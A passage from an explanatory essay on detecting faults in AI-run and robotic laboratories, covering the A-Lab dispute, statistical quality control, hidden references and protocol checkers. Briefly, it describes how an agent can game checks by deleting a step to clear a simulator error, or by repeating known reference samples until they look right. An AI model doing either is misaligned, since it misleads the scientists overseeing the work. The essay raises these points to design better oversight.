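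The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Both sides accept that the atoms in Mg₃NiO₄ are disordered. The corrected paper counts it as a successful synthesis because it accepts either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version of it, while the critics consider it a known material that the team mistook for a new one. The two sides disagree more sharply about some of the other identifications. Leeman and colleagues considered half of the 36 fits they examined too poor to support any conclusion, whereas the team says that none of its 36 confirmed cases can be fitted satisfactorily without the target compound.

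CaFe₂P₂O₉ was the only compound in the critics' table without an error. Mineralogists described a natural mineral of that composition in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, treat the episode as a warning about weak oversight of automated research. But people were involved at the step that later caused trouble. When the automatic refinement gave a poor fit, team members took over, and if they suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target. This often improved the match. In most of those cases, according to Leeman and colleagues, the disordered version was already in the standard crystal catalogue. The people checking the work had solved the fitting problem without recognising that the solution undermined the claim of novelty.

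### Targets that the A-Lab could not make

The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its 57 targets, and only 30% of the 353 recipes it tried produced the intended compound. These failures attracted less attention, but the team investigated their causes, with mixed success.

Szymanski and colleagues blamed slow reactions for 11 of the 17 failures. Their calculations showed that the last step towards each of these compounds released little energy, so the reaction might not finish in four hours. If so, more heat or more time should help. They heated new mixtures for six of the targets to higher temperatures, and reground and reheated the products for the other five. Each method produced one of the target compounds, and the critics listed both as known materials. Slow reactions remain a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the other nine failures.

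The evidence was better for a compound of calcium, chromium and phosphorus. The ingredients contained 0.66 phosphorus atoms for every metal atom, but a separate measurement of the product showed only 0.37, because some of the phosphorus had evaporated in the furnace. Another target melted and cooled into a glass instead of a crystal.

Three targets probably failed because the calculations were wrong. Every attempt at La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced a simpler compound, LaMnO₃, which the calculations predict to be highly unstable, although chemists have made it many times. If the energy of LaMnO₃ were corrected, the target would no longer appear stable. No change to the furnace or the recipe would have helped, because the mistake was in the prediction. The calculations had already predicted that the final target would be less stable than its competitors.

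### Bubbles mistaken for a software fault

An AI agent can also misread a fault while the equipment is still running. The foaming samples that Anthropic mentions came from a routine protein concentration test at Genentech. Claude was running the test with a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog essay about the partners' reports that its author drafted with AI assistance, describes what happened before Genentech's researchers stepped in.

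The protein solution was thick, and bubbles in it triggered an error. Claude treated the error as a software fault and retried in the same well with different settings. Each retry stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The researchers told Claude to move to a clean well and mix less, and it did so for the rest of the run.

Retrying is often sensible when software fails, because a failed command usually leaves everything as it was, but here each attempt changed the sample. The error message may not have helped much either. Tecan, which makes liquid handlers, describes a message on its machines that warns of a clot or air in the tip. After drawing up a sample, the machine calculates where the liquid's surface should be, then detects where the tip actually leaves the liquid. It shows the message if the two levels differ. The usual causes are a clogged tip, foam or bubbles, and a wrong description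 of the container in the software. The first two require someone to deal with the tip or the liquid, while the third is a mistake in a file. An agent that sees only the message cannot tell which of these caused it.

The Genentech researchers could recognise the foam because they knew how protein solutions behave. The account describes a single pilot, so it does not show how often agents make this mistake. A laboratory could teach the agent to recognise foam, but that might not help it with the next unfamiliar liquid.

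### Evaporation mistaken for poor pipetting

Tetsuwan Scientific, which makes software for automated biology, had no error message to interpret when it ran tests to build a better model of how precisely its robots dispense liquid. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the company measured 9,143 dispenses under 1,508 conditions.

The company analysed the results and found that roughly a third of the variation it had attributed to pipetting came from evaporation at the edge of the plate. A test like this infers the dispensed amount from a later reading of the well, so any water that evaporates in between looks like a pipetting error. Wells at the edge lose more water than those in the middle, so the apparent error also depends on position.

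Tetsuwan's staff knew about edge evaporation, as laboratory workers do, but the size of the effect surprised them. They changed the experiment to subtract background readings, fill the wells to a constant volume beforehand, exclude bubbles from the measurements and randomise the order of the dispenses. The company says designing the experiment took more effort than building the model. The final model predicted precision about 12% better than the manufacturer's datasheet did.

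More dispenses alone would not have solved the problem, because they would have given a more precise estimate of the combined effect of pipetting and evaporation. The software would still have learned to correct the robot for water that it had dispensed properly and that later evaporated.

The published accounts of this work also disagree. The essay reports that Tetsuwan's model beat the datasheet in 33 of 45 test sessions by the company's count and in 31 by Anthropic's. The accounts also differ on one recovery from bubbles. In Anthropic's version, the agent finds a centrifuge on the network and sends it commands. Tetsuwan adds that the system messaged a person, who carried the plate to the centrifuge and back. The two versions would therefore give different counts of how often the laboratory recovered without help.

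### Faults that recur, and how often

A robot can complete its commands despite the clogs, contamination and drift that recent reviews list. *AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes completing an action from running a valid experiment. A pump can carry out its command without anyone knowing how much liquid came out, and a spectrometer can return a clean measurement of the wrong target.

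Slow changes are a particular problem when software compares recipes over several weeks. Suppose the yield is proportional to the strength of a reagent, which falls by 1% each day. On day 20, the software tries a recipe that would yield 15% more than the first one if the reagent were still fresh. The measured yield will be about 6% lower than the first recipe's (1.15 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.94), so the software will reject the better recipe. A drifting detector can have the same effect even when the reagents are fresh.

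AI systems also repeatedly make infeasible proposals. da Silva and colleagues list chemical errors that language models make, including reactions that would not happen, equations that do not balance and mistakes about the three-dimensional shape of molecules. They also discuss models that design molecules chemists cannot make. Software can catch some of these errors before a robot starts the experiment, for example by rejecting an unbalanced equation, but it took a series of furnace runs to expose the A-Lab's faulty stability predictions.

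In the A-Lab's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues report an average exception rate of about 3.9% over 18 months and 2,455 samples. An exception is an error that pauses a task until a person steps in. Mechanical problems, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, caused 89% of exceptions, and communication problems between devices caused the rest. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of samples, or roughly 12. The exception rate generally fell as the team learned what could go wrong.

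The team divided the work into five tasks. If 3.9% is the average exception rate per task, as their breakdown suggests, and exceptions occur independently, about 18% of samples would have at least one exception (1 − 0.961⁵) and need help from the person supervising.

Other published figures measure different things. OpenAI and Ginkgo's count of two flawed plates in 480 covers only design errors. QuEra Computing, a quantum computing company, used Claude to write a program that restores a laser to its correct frequency. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that the program succeeded in 695 of 700 trials and did not falsely report success in the other five. The essay recommends that laboratories publish every trial, including the types of failure and how much human help each trial needed.

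Most of the errors that caused the A-Lab dispute would be missing from even a complete list of exceptions. The furnaces heated the powders, the diffractometer recorded the patterns and the software returned an answer, so no step paused for a person to inspect it. Critics found the problems because the team had published its diffraction patterns, which other chemists could compare with those of known materials.

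## How can a supervisor tell a fault from ordinary variation?

A single number can mislead without setting off an alarm, as the misread samples at the A-Lab did. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran chemistry experiments unattended overnight. The first experiment of one campaign returned a yield of exactly zero, and the automatic analysis marked the result as passing. Either no product had formed, or the software had failed to find the product's peak in the measured spectrum. The agent added a result to the statistical model that chose later experiments whenever the analysis passed and the yield was a finite number, which zero is, so a failed measurement could have entered the model as a genuine result.

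Most doubtful results are less clear-cut than a yield of zero. Yields vary from run to run even when everything works, so a supervisor has to know how much they normally vary before calling a change a fault. The methods for working this out come mostly from factories and drug-screening laboratories and long predate AI agents.

### Controls and the Z′-factor

Laboratories commonly use three kinds of control. A positive control should give a strong signal, while a negative control lacks the active ingredient and should give almost none. A blank contains no sample, so it measures the background signal from the liquid, the plate and the reader. On a protein-synthesis plate, the positive control could be a recipe with a known yield, the negative control could be the same recipe without DNA, and the blank could be plain buffer.

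If a new recipe yields nothing while the positive control beside it works, the recipe is probably at fault. If both yield nothing, the result is little evidence about the recipe. In the earlier example, one negative result lowered a drug's chance of working from 50% to 15%. If the run also included a positive control that exposes nine out of ten faulty runs, and that control worked, the chance falls to about 2%. For a researcher who started at 90%, the chance falls to about 16%, compared with 62% without the control. Controls can still miss a fault that affects only the test wells, such as a clog in a pipette tip that isn't used for the control wells.

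Drug screeners also need to know how clearly an assay separates a strong signal from none. Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg (1999) proposed a measure in *A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation*. The version for controls is the Z′-factor:

Z′ = 1 − 3(s_p + s_n) / |m_p − m_n|

Here m_p and m_n are the average readings of the positive and negative controls, and s_p and s_n are their standard deviations. Suppose the positive controls average 1,000 units with a standard deviation of 50, and the negative controls average 200 with a standard deviation of 30. Nearly all readings fall within three standard deviations of their average, so the positives are almost always above 850 and the negatives below 290. The gap between 290 and 850 is 560 units, which is 70% of the 800 units between the two averages, so Z′ is 0.70.

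| Invented plate | Positive: mean (SD) | Negative: mean (SD) | Z′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 (50) | 200 (30) | 0.70 |
| Erratic dispensing | 1,000 (130) | 200 (30) | 0.40 |
| Weak positive control | 600 (50) | 200 (30) | 0.40 |
| Detector 30% less sensitive | 700 (35) | 140 (21) | 0.70 |

Two different problems lower Z′ to 0.40. The fading detector doesn't change Z′, because it shrinks every mean and standard deviation by the same proportion. A supervisor therefore needs the control averages as well as Z′.

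Under the usual convention, set out in *Facile high-throughput forward chemical genetic screening*, an assay that scores above 0.5 is excellent, one between 0 and 0.5 is acceptable and one below 0 is unacceptable. These cut-offs are only rough guides. According to ICCB-Longwood, a screening facility at Harvard, assays that silence genes often score below 0.5 even under the best conditions and still produce useful results. The facility also finds that real screens rarely match the quality of pilot tests with controls. Comparing a plate with earlier plates from the same assay is more informative than comparing it with a universal threshold.

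The estimate is also unreliable when a plate has few controls. With only four positive wells, the true standard deviation could plausibly be about 0.6 to 3.7 times the measured one. *Optimization of a High-Throughput Human Papillomavirus Neutralizing Antibody Assay* reports a Z-factor of 0.66 with a narrow margin, from 0.64 to 0.69, but this came from filling 304 wells of a 384-well plate with controls. Using that many controls makes sense for a one-time validation of an assay, but it would leave hardly any room for experiments on a working plate.

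### What repeats can and cannot average out

Noise is random variation that averages out over more repeats, but only if the repeats are really separate. Samples that share a day or a reagent lot also share a batch effect, a difference that shifts all of them together. If the variance (the square of the standard deviation) between batches is s_b² and the variance between wells in the same batch is s_w², the average of n wells in each of b batches has a variance of

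s_b²/b + s_w²/(bn)

Suppose the variance between batches and the variance between wells within a batch both equal 1. The mean of eight wells in a single batch then has a variance of 1 + 1/8 = 1.125. The mean of two wells in each of four batches has a variance of 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375, which is two-thirds lower for the same number of wells. Adding wells to a single batch can never bring the variance below 1. Batches cost more than wells because each needs fresh preparation and perhaps another day, so an agent told to minimise the cost per reading will tend to add wells instead, even though extra batches are more useful. Reading the same well again is cheaper still, but as Xu and colleagues point out, it measures only how repeatable the reading is.

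The order of the repeats matters too. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) warn that running one condition several times in a row gives a biased estimate of a laboratory's precision. They recommend running a randomly chosen condition before each repeat, which is closer to a real campaign. For example, an instrument that leaves traces of one sample in the next will look very precise if every sample is the same.

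Averaging repeats does not remove a systematic error, because the error pushes every repeat in the same direction. In simulations of biological networks, *Impact of measurement noise, experimental design, and estimation methods* found that going from one replicate to six made the estimates more precise but no more accurate. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), Delley, Coller and colleagues at Google had an agent dilute four dyes step by step, with each step meant to halve the concentration. Three of the dyes showed both systematic and random error. Each step reduced their concentration by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5, and the replicates disagreed widely. The agent noticed the systematic error because it had the expected factor of 2 for comparison. At a factor of 1.45, the dye would be about 25 times too concentrated after ten steps.

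To compare two groups of samples, a laboratory can work out the number of repeats beforehand. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If d is the size of the difference in standard deviations, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

A difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 independent samples per group. Half a standard deviation takes 63, while two standard deviations take only four. (Exact tests need slightly more when the groups are small.)

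GPT-5's campaign at Ginkgo tested four copies of each mixture, so it could reliably distinguish two mixtures only if their yields differed by about two standard deviations. That meant a difference of 80% at first, when the standard deviation among copies was 40%, and about 34% once it had fallen to 17%. In Volk and Abolhasani's simulations, noisier measurements likewise made a search algorithm slower and less certain. They add that a faster laboratory often cannot make up for imprecise measurements.

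The best result on a plate deserves particular suspicion. If all 78 mixtures on one of those plates were equally good and copies varied by 17%, the highest average would still be about 20% above the rest by chance. Xu and colleagues therefore insist on confirming a winner with fresh measurements, because the data used to select it include the chance variation that may have put it first.

AI agents don't yet seem to judge well when to repeat a measurement. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models 60 noisy measurements each in a simulated assay. The models could use each measurement to test a new protein variant or retest an old one, and at the end they had to name the best variant. On an artificial set of variants, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used between 75% and 94% of their measurements on retests. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14%, and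 in 78% of its campaigns it chose a variant it had measured only once. All five models chose worse variants than a simple script that used about 24% of its measurements on retests.

No single share of the budget for retests is ideal for every assay. In the artificial set, the ten best variants were so similar that noise could easily change their order. When Karim and Keon used data from two real proteins, the best variants were much further apart, and the best scripts spent at most 1% of their budget on retests. Supervisors could run this kind of simulation with their own assay's noise before they give an agent a real budget. Karim and Keon's agents had no tools, and an agent with statistical software might do better.

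### Charts that follow an assay over time

A plate's controls show whether an assay worked that day. Laboratories detect slower changes with control charts, which the physicist Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. Shewhart distinguished common causes, the many small influences always present in a process, from assignable causes, which are specific changes such as a worn pump or a bad reagent lot. A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits three standard deviations above and below its normal average. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for an assignable cause.

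In a self-driving laboratory, the yields of new recipes don't belong on such a chart, because they are expected to vary as the agent changes the recipe. Xu and colleagues recommend placing stable reference materials, blanks and controls among the experimental samples and tracking those. The team should choose the trigger before the run. When the trigger is reached, the laboratory pauses the optimisation, sets aside every result since the last good check, recalibrates and measures the references again. The campaign report should state which results the team discarded and whether its conclusions depend on them.

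With a stable process and normally distributed noise, 0.27% of points fall outside the limits by chance, or about one false alarm per 370 points. Limits that keep false alarms this rare also delay the detection of real changes. If the average shifts by one standard deviation, each new point has only about a 2.3% chance of crossing a limit, so the chart takes about 44 points on average to flag the change. GPT-5's campaign ran 480 plates in six months. At that pace, with one reference reading per plate, collecting 44 points would have taken about two and a half weeks, and the agent would have learned from faulty data throughout.

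Users can add rules that flag patterns inside the limits, such as a long series of points on one side of the average. According to SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL*, applying all eight common rules reduces the number of points needed to detect a one-standard-deviation shift to about 9.7, but false alarms then occur about every 88 points.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart makes a better trade by adding up small deviations. Let y be a reading's distance from the normal average, measured in standard deviations. For upward shifts, the running total C after each reading is

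C_new = max(0, C_old + y − k)

A second total uses −y to detect downward shifts. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, explains that k is usually half the shift the user wants to detect, or 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. If the readings are 0.8, 1.3, 0.6 and 1.5, the total for upward shifts rises to 0.3, 1.1, 1.2 and then 2.2, although no single reading would stand out on a Shewhart chart.

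While the process is stable, subtracting k pulls the total back towards zero. After a shift of one standard deviation, each reading adds 0.5 on average, so a total that starts near zero reaches a limit of 5 after about ten readings. False alarms occur about once in 465 readings. The supervisor can also estimate when the change began from the last time the total was zero, which helps in deciding how many results to set aside. Shewhart charts detect large, sudden jumps slightly faster, and a laboratory can easily run both.

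The standards organisation ASTM describes a refinery products testing laboratory that measured the same control material once a week for 55 weeks. The ordinary control chart showed no sign of a large upset, though all 11 points from week 40 to week 50 were below the average. A related chart, which plots a moving average with a 10% weight on the newest reading, showed a clear downward trend and was outside its limit from week 45.

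### When most alarms are false

Software can monitor far more signals than a person can, so it also raises more false alarms. If an agent monitors 100 independent signals with three-standard-deviation limits, the chance that at least one crosses a limit in a run with no fault is 1 − 0.9973^100, or about 24%. Widening the limits to four standard deviations reduces this to about 0.6%, but a Shewhart chart then takes about 740 readings on average to flag a shift of one standard deviation. Laboratory signals are rarely independent, so false alarms may also come in clusters that look more convincing than they should.

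If faults are rare, even a fairly good alarm can be wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose 5% of runs are faulty, and an alarm goes off in 60% of faulty runs and 5% of sound ones. In 1,000 runs, it will go off in 30 of the 50 faulty runs and about 48 of the 950 sound ones. Only 39% of its alarms are real, and it misses 20 faulty runs. If the laboratory becomes more reliable and only 1% of runs are faulty, the share of real alarms from the same alarm falls to 11%.

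Stopping the campaign at every alarm will waste much of the laboratory's time, but a supervisor who gets used to false alarms may ignore a real one. An inexpensive second test helps with both problems. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, the chance of a fault rises from 39% after one alarm to 88% after two. However, both tests go off for only 36% of faults, so a negative second test doesn't prove that the run was sound. Independence is also easy to lose, because two checks that use the same detector will share its errors, as the three worm laboratories' scanners did.

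### Correcting for noise can add more of it

An agent that controls instruments can respond to a deviation by changing a setting, which is harmful if the deviation was only noise. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this problem with an experiment, described by the Deming Institute, in which someone tries to hit a target on a sheet of paper by dropping a marble through a funnel. Quality America's *tampering effects and diagnosis* lists the four rules Deming compared. The best rule for a stable process is to aim the funnel at the target and leave it there. Another is to move the funnel after every drop by the full distance of the miss, in the opposite direction.

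Imagine a liquid handler that dispenses 100 microlitres on average, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1 microlitre. It happens to dispense 101, so the agent lowers the setting by 1. The random error is gone by the next dispense, but the correction remains. If e is the random error of each dispense, every later deviation from 100 is

deviation = e_new − e_previous

The two errors are independent, so their variances add. The variance doubles from 1 to 2, and the standard deviation rises by 41%. The agent has followed a rule that sounds careful, and each of its corrections would look reasonable in the log.

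Another of Deming's rules, a more harmful one, is to move the funnel over the spot where the last marble came to rest. The errors then accumulate, and the marbles wander further from the target. The same would happen if an agent used each run's result as the standard for calibrating the next. After 25 runs, the standard deviation would be five times as large as after the first.

Macgregor (1990) objected in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* that processes best left alone are uncommon in continuous industrial production, where active control has worked very well for decades. Real equipment drifts, and the error grows if no one corrects it. The objection also applies to laboratories, because reagents age and detectors lose sensitivity.

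A partial correction is a reasonable compromise. If the agent corrects a fraction g of each deviation, the variance of a stable process becomes 2/(2 − g) times as large. At g = 0.2, the increase is only 11%. A real, lasting offset shrinks by a fifth with each correction, and after ten corrections only about a tenth of it remains. A laboratory can reduce the added variance further by allowing corrections only after a control chart has signalled a change.

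Reducing the noise itself requires changing the process, which neither approach does. In the Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*, the team's catapult shots became much more consistent when the team stopped the catapult from moving and agreed on one way to hold and launch it. Ginkgo's staff made a similar change when they reformulated the stock solutions.

### Random positions and hidden references

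A supervisor cannot tell from a chart of reference samples that one recipe was always in the worst wells. Tetsuwan found that water evaporates faster at the edge of a plate, and 76 of the 384 wells on a standard plate are on its outer edge. If software always puts all four copies of a recipe there, the supervisor cannot separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of its position. Random placement turns most of the edge effect into noise, and the chance that all four copies land on the edge is then about 0.14%.

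The same applies to days and reagent lots. Wan and Zhu (2026) built *TwinLab-Bench*, a test in which AI agents investigate problems taken from real laboratory records. Some of its tasks contain a measurement that looks decisive but has another possible explanation, for example because every sample measured on one date also came from one batch. More analysis of such data cannot separate the effect of the date from that of the batch, so the laboratory has to spread each batch over several dates or include the same reference in every batch.

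References work best when the agent doesn't know which samples are references. An agent that can identify them may repeat them until they look right or adjust its analysis to fit them, without any intention to deceive. The references will then look better than the rest of the plate. A person or a separate program can instead add coded references that look like ordinary samples and keep the key where the agent cannot read it. The supervisor compares the results with the key only after the agent has recorded its interpretation. Hiding the references is harder when the agent designs every recipe, because it will notice an extra well. One solution is to reserve some wells on each plate for coded samples that include both references and genuine unknowns.

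The laboratory can measure how good its alarms are by making some of the hidden samples deliberately faulty. Xu and colleagues propose counting the share of invalid results that a system rejects, and they would count a planted fault only if it spoiled the measurement. The laboratory should also count how many sound samples the system rejects, since both figures determine how many alarms are real. Measuring a low error rate takes many samples. If all 30 hidden references come out correctly, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

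A reference that reads 30% low is strong evidence that something has changed, but a weak reagent, a fading detector or a transfer that delivers too little sample could each cause that reading. In one of Wan and Zhu's tasks, an assay for sugar in oysters read about 30% low. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never tested the step that transferred 1 microlitre of sample. That step was delivering only about 70% of the intended amount, which accounts for the size of the error. To find the fault, the agent would have had to test that transfer separately.

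## Which faults can be caught before or during a run?

The short transfer in the oyster assay was discovered only after the run, from a wrong result. Earlier checks can catch a fault while the samples are still intact. The checks happen in a fixed order. Software first simulates the written instructions, then a person or camera confirms what is on the deck (the robot's work surface). Sensors monitor the robot as it works, and final tests show whether the measurement is usable. Each check compares the run with a description of how it should go, so it misses any fault the description doesn't cover.

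### Reading the protocol

The simplest checks enforce rules of form. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent that writes protocols for software that schedules laboratory devices. The software rejects a protocol if it names a device that the laboratory doesn't have, sets a value outside the permitted range or makes two tasks wait for each other. It returns all the errors together, and the agent corrects them and resubmits. In 65 trials on simulated laboratories, 63 protocols needed no further correction. In one of the two failures, the agent mixed colours without first fetching a beaker, a mistake that rules about devices and ranges don't cover.

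A protocol can also be correct in form and still ruin the assay. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA, and a control with no DNA to copy should produce nothing. If a robot uses the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for this control, it will carry DNA into the control and spoil it without reporting an error.

In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) wrote 22 rules to prevent mistakes of this kind in five families of assay. Their system works with the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost liquid handler. Before a run, a language model receives the rules, a guide to the robot's commands and the protocol's code. It identifies the assay, checks the protocol against each rule in turn, and passes or fails it.

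The team tested five language models on 24 protocols, 13 of which contained one planted error each. All five found all 13. They also correctly flagged two official tutorial protocols that reused a tip, which the team had labelled correct. They wrongly failed between one and three of the other nine. Without the rules, they still found every planted error, but four of the five raised six to eight false alarms. A simpler program that searched the code for fixed patterns missed five errors, mostly because it couldn't follow how one part of the code affected another.

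This test involved only code, with no liquids. Each planted error broke exactly one of the 22 rules, so the perfect score shows that the models can apply a rule they have been given, but it is weak evidence that they can catch mistakes no rule describes.

Wrong quantities are harder to catch with rules, because the correct amount depends on the experiment. AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a chemist's request into instructions for a liquid handler called Big Kahuna, and a language model checks the instructions. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of checking in *AutoLabs*. In a guided check, the model answers one narrow question at a time, such as whether the procedure uses the right set of vials. In an unguided check, it reads the whole procedure alongside the original conversation, looks for any mistake and can rewrite the steps up to five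 times.

The team measured error by comparing the amount of each chemical in each vial with an expert's written procedure. Unguided checks cut the error by 37% for a single agent without a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering), and by more than half for the other configurations. Some of this gain may come from the checker, which always used a reasoning model even when the agent it checked did not. The paper's larger figure, a cut of over 85% on complex tasks, comes from giving the agents reasoning models, not from the self-checks. For example, when one request called for a 1% solution of ethylene carbonate, the weaker models calculated as if the liquid were pure.

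Guided checks were better at getting the steps right than unguided checks, which tended to split the addition of water into extra steps. This wasted time but didn't necessarily change the final mixture. With either method, some procedures still lacked heating, stirring or capping steps. An expert engineer who worked with AutoLabs improved most of the results but also overlooked several missing stirring commands.

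AutoLabs used GPT-4o and o3-mini, and newer models probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes. Its scores measure agreement with an expert's text, not whether the chemistry worked. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the physical robot fully executed only two of the five test experiments.

### Simulating volumes and positions

A simulator goes through a protocol's commands in order and tracks where each plate is and how much liquid each well should hold. Suppose a robot must put 10 microlitres into each of 96 wells, 960 in total, from a reservoir holding 1,000 microlitres. If the tip can't reach the last 50 microlitres, only 950 are available and the last well gets air. A simulator that includes this unreachable volume will reject the protocol.

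The user then changes the reservoir to 1,100 microlitres in the file, and the simulation passes. If the person who fills the reservoir pours in only 900, the simulation still passes, but the last 11 wells get air. The simulator cannot check whether the starting volumes are correct.

*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtoPilot, a system that writes biological protocols and the code to run them. Its programs must pass three tests: the code must be valid Python, its values must match the written procedure, and the robot's own software must then accept it. That software rejects a program if two items occupy one position, a volume is outside the pipette's range or a container doesn't fit. On 294 tasks in molecular and synthetic biology, 96.6% of ProtoPilot's programs passed all three tests,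 compared with 35% for the best general-purpose language model. The tests therefore stop many programs that would not have run properly.

Jiang and colleagues also carried out some of the workflows with real DNA and bacteria. In one, which built new DNA from short pieces, the robot's program was acceptable but two biological steps failed: copying the vector (the carrier DNA that holds the new piece) and getting the DNA into bacteria. The tests had established only that the robot could execute the program, not that the reaction would work. ProtoPilot revised the protocol after these failures, and later experiments produced the right DNA.

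Some simulators also model the laboratory in three dimensions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act on physical equipment, describes a system called PRISM that runs each protocol in a virtual copy of the laboratory to find physical and sequencing errors. Setty and colleagues note that PRISM models the movement of robots and plates but not the liquid inside a pipette tip.

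Agents can use a simulator's error messages to repair their own code. The survey describes an early system for the OT-2 that returned these messages to GPT-4 for up to five rounds. Someone still needs to compare the final program with the original request, because an agent can also remove an error message by deleting the step that caused it.

### Confirming what is on the deck

A correct program will fail if someone has put the wrong plate in position 3. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) describes a camera check for the Opentrons Flex, a newer robot from the maker of the OT-2. Software compares a picture of the deck with the protocol, position by position, in a median of 2.1 seconds. Its results closely matched the protocol from three camera positions and under two kinds of lighting, but the test covered only one laboratory and a few workflows.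 The operator decides what to do and can correct the deck before starting. The system doesn't detect a single missing tip or tube, and it doesn't measure volumes, so it would miss the underfilled reservoir.

Racks can also end up out of place later, when a robot carries them between instruments. If a rack is badly seated, the instrument's needle can miss the vial or break. Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues (2025) built a system to catch this at the University of Liverpool, described in *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*. After each placement, a camera photographs the rack, and a small vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in words, checks whether it is in place. If the rack has shifted sideways, the robot nudges it and looks again. If it has rotated, the workflow pauses for a person to step in.

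The team trained and tested the model on a set of 540 labelled images. It answered correctly on 97.9% of the test images, compared with 42.9% before training. In another 200 tests, people moved racks and plates by hand on the real equipment, and LIRA made five mistakes (2.5%). Zhou and colleagues don't say how many of these were false alarms. One of their workflows includes 11 placements, so at that error rate at least one check would be wrong in about 24% of runs (1 − 0.975¹¹). The robot made no placement errors of its own during testing, so all the evidence comes from errors that people staged.

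LIRA can also detect whether an instrument's door is open. Like the deck camera, it checks the position of equipment and not the contents of the tubes, so neither system would catch a vial that was in the correct hole but held the wrong clear liquid.

### Watching the robot work

More expensive liquid handlers from companies such as Hamilton and Tecan, which cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000, measure the pressure in each pipetting channel during a transfer. A clog or an air bubble changes how the pressure varies over time, and Hamilton's software compares that pattern with the range expected for the type of liquid. The OT-2 has no pressure sensors, so AEGIS adds a webcam.

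The camera photographs the pipette tip four times during every transfer, as it draws up liquid, carries it, releases it and moves away. A statistical model learns the patterns in normal transfers and uses them to reconstruct each new set of pictures. If the reconstruction is poor, the transfer was unusual. Training the model doesn't require examples of failure, which are hard to collect.

Setty and colleagues tested this model on plates that were new to it. It caught 23 of 36 planted faults but also flagged 6 of 10 normal transfers. It detected five of the six cases in which the tip released nothing, but only one of six air bubbles. It detected a third of the cases in which the tip released three-quarters of its liquid.

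These results come from a pipette that holds up to 1,000 microlitres. With a 20-microlitre pipette, the model caught only 31% of faults, because its tip takes up fewer pixels. The faulty transfer in the oyster assay involved 1 microlitre, so this camera would probably have missed it.

In the test, 23 of the model's 29 alarms were real, but only because planted faults outnumbered normal transfers. On a 96-well plate with one bad well, the same false-alarm rate (6 of 10 normal transfers) would produce about 57 false alarms. Ten normal transfers are too few to measure that rate well, but even a much lower rate would make the model unsuitable for stopping a run.

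In the live system, the model therefore only selects transfers for a closer look. It first calibrates on six wells that should be normal, such as standards or controls. If several transfers into those wells share a fault, the model may treat it as normal for the rest of the run. The model then passes unusual transfers, about 16% of the total, to Claude Opus 4.7, which examines the pictures and decides whether to pause the robot. The laboratory can also have Claude examine every transfer, which raises the estimated cost from $1.63 to $10.33 per plate. Setty and colleagues tested both settings with planted faults, running each combination five times.

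| Planted fault | Liquid | Caught when Claude sees unusual transfers | Caught when Claude sees every transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip releases only part of the liquid | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tip releases only part of the liquid | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tip releases only part of the liquid | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Tip draws up no liquid | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip attached | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested |

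Water is almost invisible in a clear plastic tip, and many laboratory reagents look like water, so the results with dyes are probably better than a typical biology laboratory could expect. In one of the water runs, Claude also paused the robot over a normal well. Setty and colleagues have not reported a test of the camera during a real assay.

The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a failed transfer. If the protocol uses one tip for several wells, the next well may already be contaminated by then. The delay is also too long to protect against physical danger. That protection requires an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action regardless of the software's commands.

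Staging failures on real equipment is slow and sometimes hazardous, so few recordings exist for training a monitor. In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) generated more than 20,000 recordings in a simulated chemistry laboratory. They produced 11 types of failure by shifting the robot's movements, changing properties such as friction and liquid thickness, and skipping or reversing steps. They then trained a vision-language model to identify whether something had gone wrong, when, and how to correct it.

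In familiar settings, this model was right 90.8% of the time about whether an attempt had failed. Its accuracy fell to 71.0% with new objects in a new scene. The general-purpose models tested in familiar settings, including GPT-5.4, scored between 47% and 60%, which is close to guessing if about half the attempts are failures. Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it isn't clear how many of the errors were false alarms.

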